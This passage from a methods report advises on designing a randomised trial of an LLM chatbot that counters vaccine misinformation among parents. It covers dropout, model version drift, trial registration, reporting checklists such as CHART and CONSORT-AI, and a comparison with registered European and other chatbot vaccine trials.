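The analysis should therefore include everyone assigned to a group. Sehgal and colleagues did this with multiple imputation, which fills in each missing answer several times using similar participants' answers. In their trial, the parents who left had been slightly more hesitant about vaccines at the start, and the method can adjust for that because the researchers had measured it. It can't adjust for differences they didn't measure, such as how much the conversation annoyed a parent. The model trial should repeat its analysis assuming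 that parents who left the chatbot group kept their original belief. If the chatbot's advantage disappears, the researchers should say that dropout could explain the original result.

They can also prevent some of the loss by giving everyone a one-minute practice chat before assigning groups. Most people who dislike typing to an AI will leave then, before they can unbalance the comparison, but the results will apply only to parents who are willing to chat.

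### Forced attention and paid participants

A trial that makes parents spend equal time on the chatbot and the leaflet shows which persuades better when people pay attention. A second trial should test which does more good when parents can ignore both. It should send half of the parents a link to the chatbot and half a link to the leaflet, without payment or a minimum time, and then check every child's vaccination records.

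That trial would have to be far larger. If a fifth of parents open the chatbot and it raises vaccination among them by five percentage points, vaccination across the whole group rises by one point. Detecting a rise from 20% to 21% takes about 25,500 parents per group. A health service could reach that many only by adding the links to reminders it already sends, which would also make the trial cheap for its size.

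Paid survey panels are convenient but unrepresentative. The Pennsylvania parents, who earned the equivalent of $18 an hour, were 80% white and 72% women, and most were fairly familiar with AI. The model trial should recruit through clinics and vaccination registers instead. It can pay parents for completing surveys, but the payment should be the same in every group and not depend on finishing the conversation.

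### Models that change during the trial

*Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* warns that the same chatbot name may refer to different underlying models over time. If the company updates its model halfway through recruitment, the result will be an average of two chatbots, and the researchers may not know it. Researchers should use a dated version that the company promises to keep available, as Sehgal and colleagues did with GPT-4o, and record the instructions and settings. Assigning parents to all the groups throughout recruitment also protects the comparison if vaccine news changes.

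A model fixed for the trial will probably be out of date by the time the results appear. The researchers can give its replacement the opening messages from the trial and run the same fact-checks on its answers. This will reveal new errors, but it can't show whether the replacement is equally persuasive. A major change in the model would justify a smaller trial comparing the new model with the leaflet.

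### Registration, transcripts and code

Before the first parent joins, the researchers should publish a plan in an official trial registry. Otherwise they could try several outcomes and report whichever one favours the chatbot. The plan should specify:

- the main comparison, which is belief at six weeks in the chatbot and leaflet groups;
- every other outcome and when they will measure it;
- how they will handle missing answers, failed attention checks and very fast responses;
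- any subgroups they will analyse, such as the strongest believers.

Sehgal and colleagues registered the plan for their Pennsylvania trial in advance on AsPredicted, a site for research plans, but added the trial to ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry, only after it had ended. The plan said they would exclude parents who failed attention checks or finished implausibly fast. They instead kept everyone, which better preserves the random assignment, and disclosed the change. Readers can judge that decision because the original plan, including its exclusion rules, is public.

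The researchers should save every conversation and the exact instructions given to the model, and publish them after removing anything that could identify a family. They should also publish the data and the code that turns them into results. The 2024 conspiracy study had an error in the code that merged its data, which a second analyst might have caught by rerunning everything from the raw files before publication.

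A checklist can help researchers report all this. In *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) present CHART, a checklist of 12 items and 39 sub-items that they developed with 531 clinicians, researchers, editors, patients and others. They had reviewed 137 early studies of chatbots' health advice and found that fewer than 40% reported basics such as the date of the test or the number of prompts. Researchers who follow CHART report the model's version and release date, the prompts and how they developed them, all of the chatbot's replies, the standard for a correct answer, and any harmful or misleading responses.

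CHART is for studies that put questions to a chatbot and grade its replies, and does not cover randomised trials. Until an extension exists, Huo and colleagues advise using it together with the checklist for the study's design, which for randomised trials is CONSORT. *Conversational Agents to Support Pain Management* describes SPIRIT-AI, for trial plans, and CONSORT-AI, for trial reports, which were adapted from existing checklists for research on AI treatments and published in 2020. The model trial should follow SPIRIT-AI when it registers, CONSORT-AI when it reports its results, and CHART for the fact-checking. A trial with a weak design could still complete every item on these checklists, even if it compared a chatbot with nothing and measured belief a minute later.

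### How registered trials compare

The closest registered trial is the European one led by Leesa Lin, ClinicalTrials.gov entry NCT07551986, which Syfrah reproduces.

| | Model trial | European trial |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | 6,000 who believe the autism claim and have a child due for MMR | 5,000 with a child under 18, whatever they believe |
| Main comparison | Leaflet, read for equal time | UNICEF infographic |
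| Main outcome | Belief in one false claim | Number of correct answers about ten statements |
| Timing | Immediately and at six weeks | In the same session of 20 to 30 minutes |
| Vaccination | Official records at six months | Not listed as an outcome |
| Other outcomes | Trust, belief in true claims, harmful answers | Self-efficacy, meaning confidence in one's own ability |

The European trial has a real active comparator and plenty of participants. If it divides them equally, it can detect a difference of:

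4 / √2,500 = 0.08

The infographic covers the same three misleading techniques as the chatbot, and each technique appears in two of the six false statements, so the content favours neither group. But a parent can read three short myths in about a minute. Unless the researchers also equalise the time, the chatbot could do better because parents spend longer with it.

The scoring also favors answering "false", because the score is the total number correct and six of the ten statements are false. A parent who guesses at random gets five right on average, while one who calls everything false gets six. A chatbot that only made parents more suspicious could therefore raise their scores. Reporting scores for the true and false statements separately would reveal this without changing the questionnaire.

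According to the entry, the investigators and the people assessing outcomes will not know which group each parent is in. This does little to prevent demand effects, because the parents answer the questions themselves and know what they have just seen.

The dates in the entry need correcting. The team listed 1 April 2026 as both the start and completion of the trial, but submitted the entry on 20 April and still marked the trial as not yet recruiting. The 1 April dates are probably placeholders. If parents had taken part that day, nobody could tell from the registry whether the team had chosen its outcomes before seeing their answers. The entry for a British trial of 1,000 parents with the same two groups, NCT07488962, has the same problem, with start and completion dates of 1 March and a submission date of 9 March (Syfrah, 2026).

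Other registered trials focus on vaccination. ISRCTN's *Why do chatbots work?* (2024) is the registry entry for a trial of how chatbot features affect uptake of COVID-19 and flu vaccines over four weeks. Trials like this could show which features help, such as answering questions or finding an appointment. Fudan University in Shanghai plans to randomise groups of families in a trial of flu vaccination among children aged 6 to 59 months, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Vaccine Chatbot for Improving Influenza Vaccination Uptake*.

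Fudan also plans a trial of an LLM chatbot for women and girls aged 15 to 26. DecenTrialz's *Evaluation of a Vaccine Chatbot on HPV Vaccine Confidence and Hesitancy* lists Merck Sharp & Dohme, which makes HPV vaccines, as a collaborator. The mother in the example already distrusts studies that drug companies pay for, though a company's involvement doesn't make a result wrong. Researchers who work with a manufacturer should tell people about its involvement before they agree to take part, and keep control of the chatbot's instructions, the analysis and the decision to publish.
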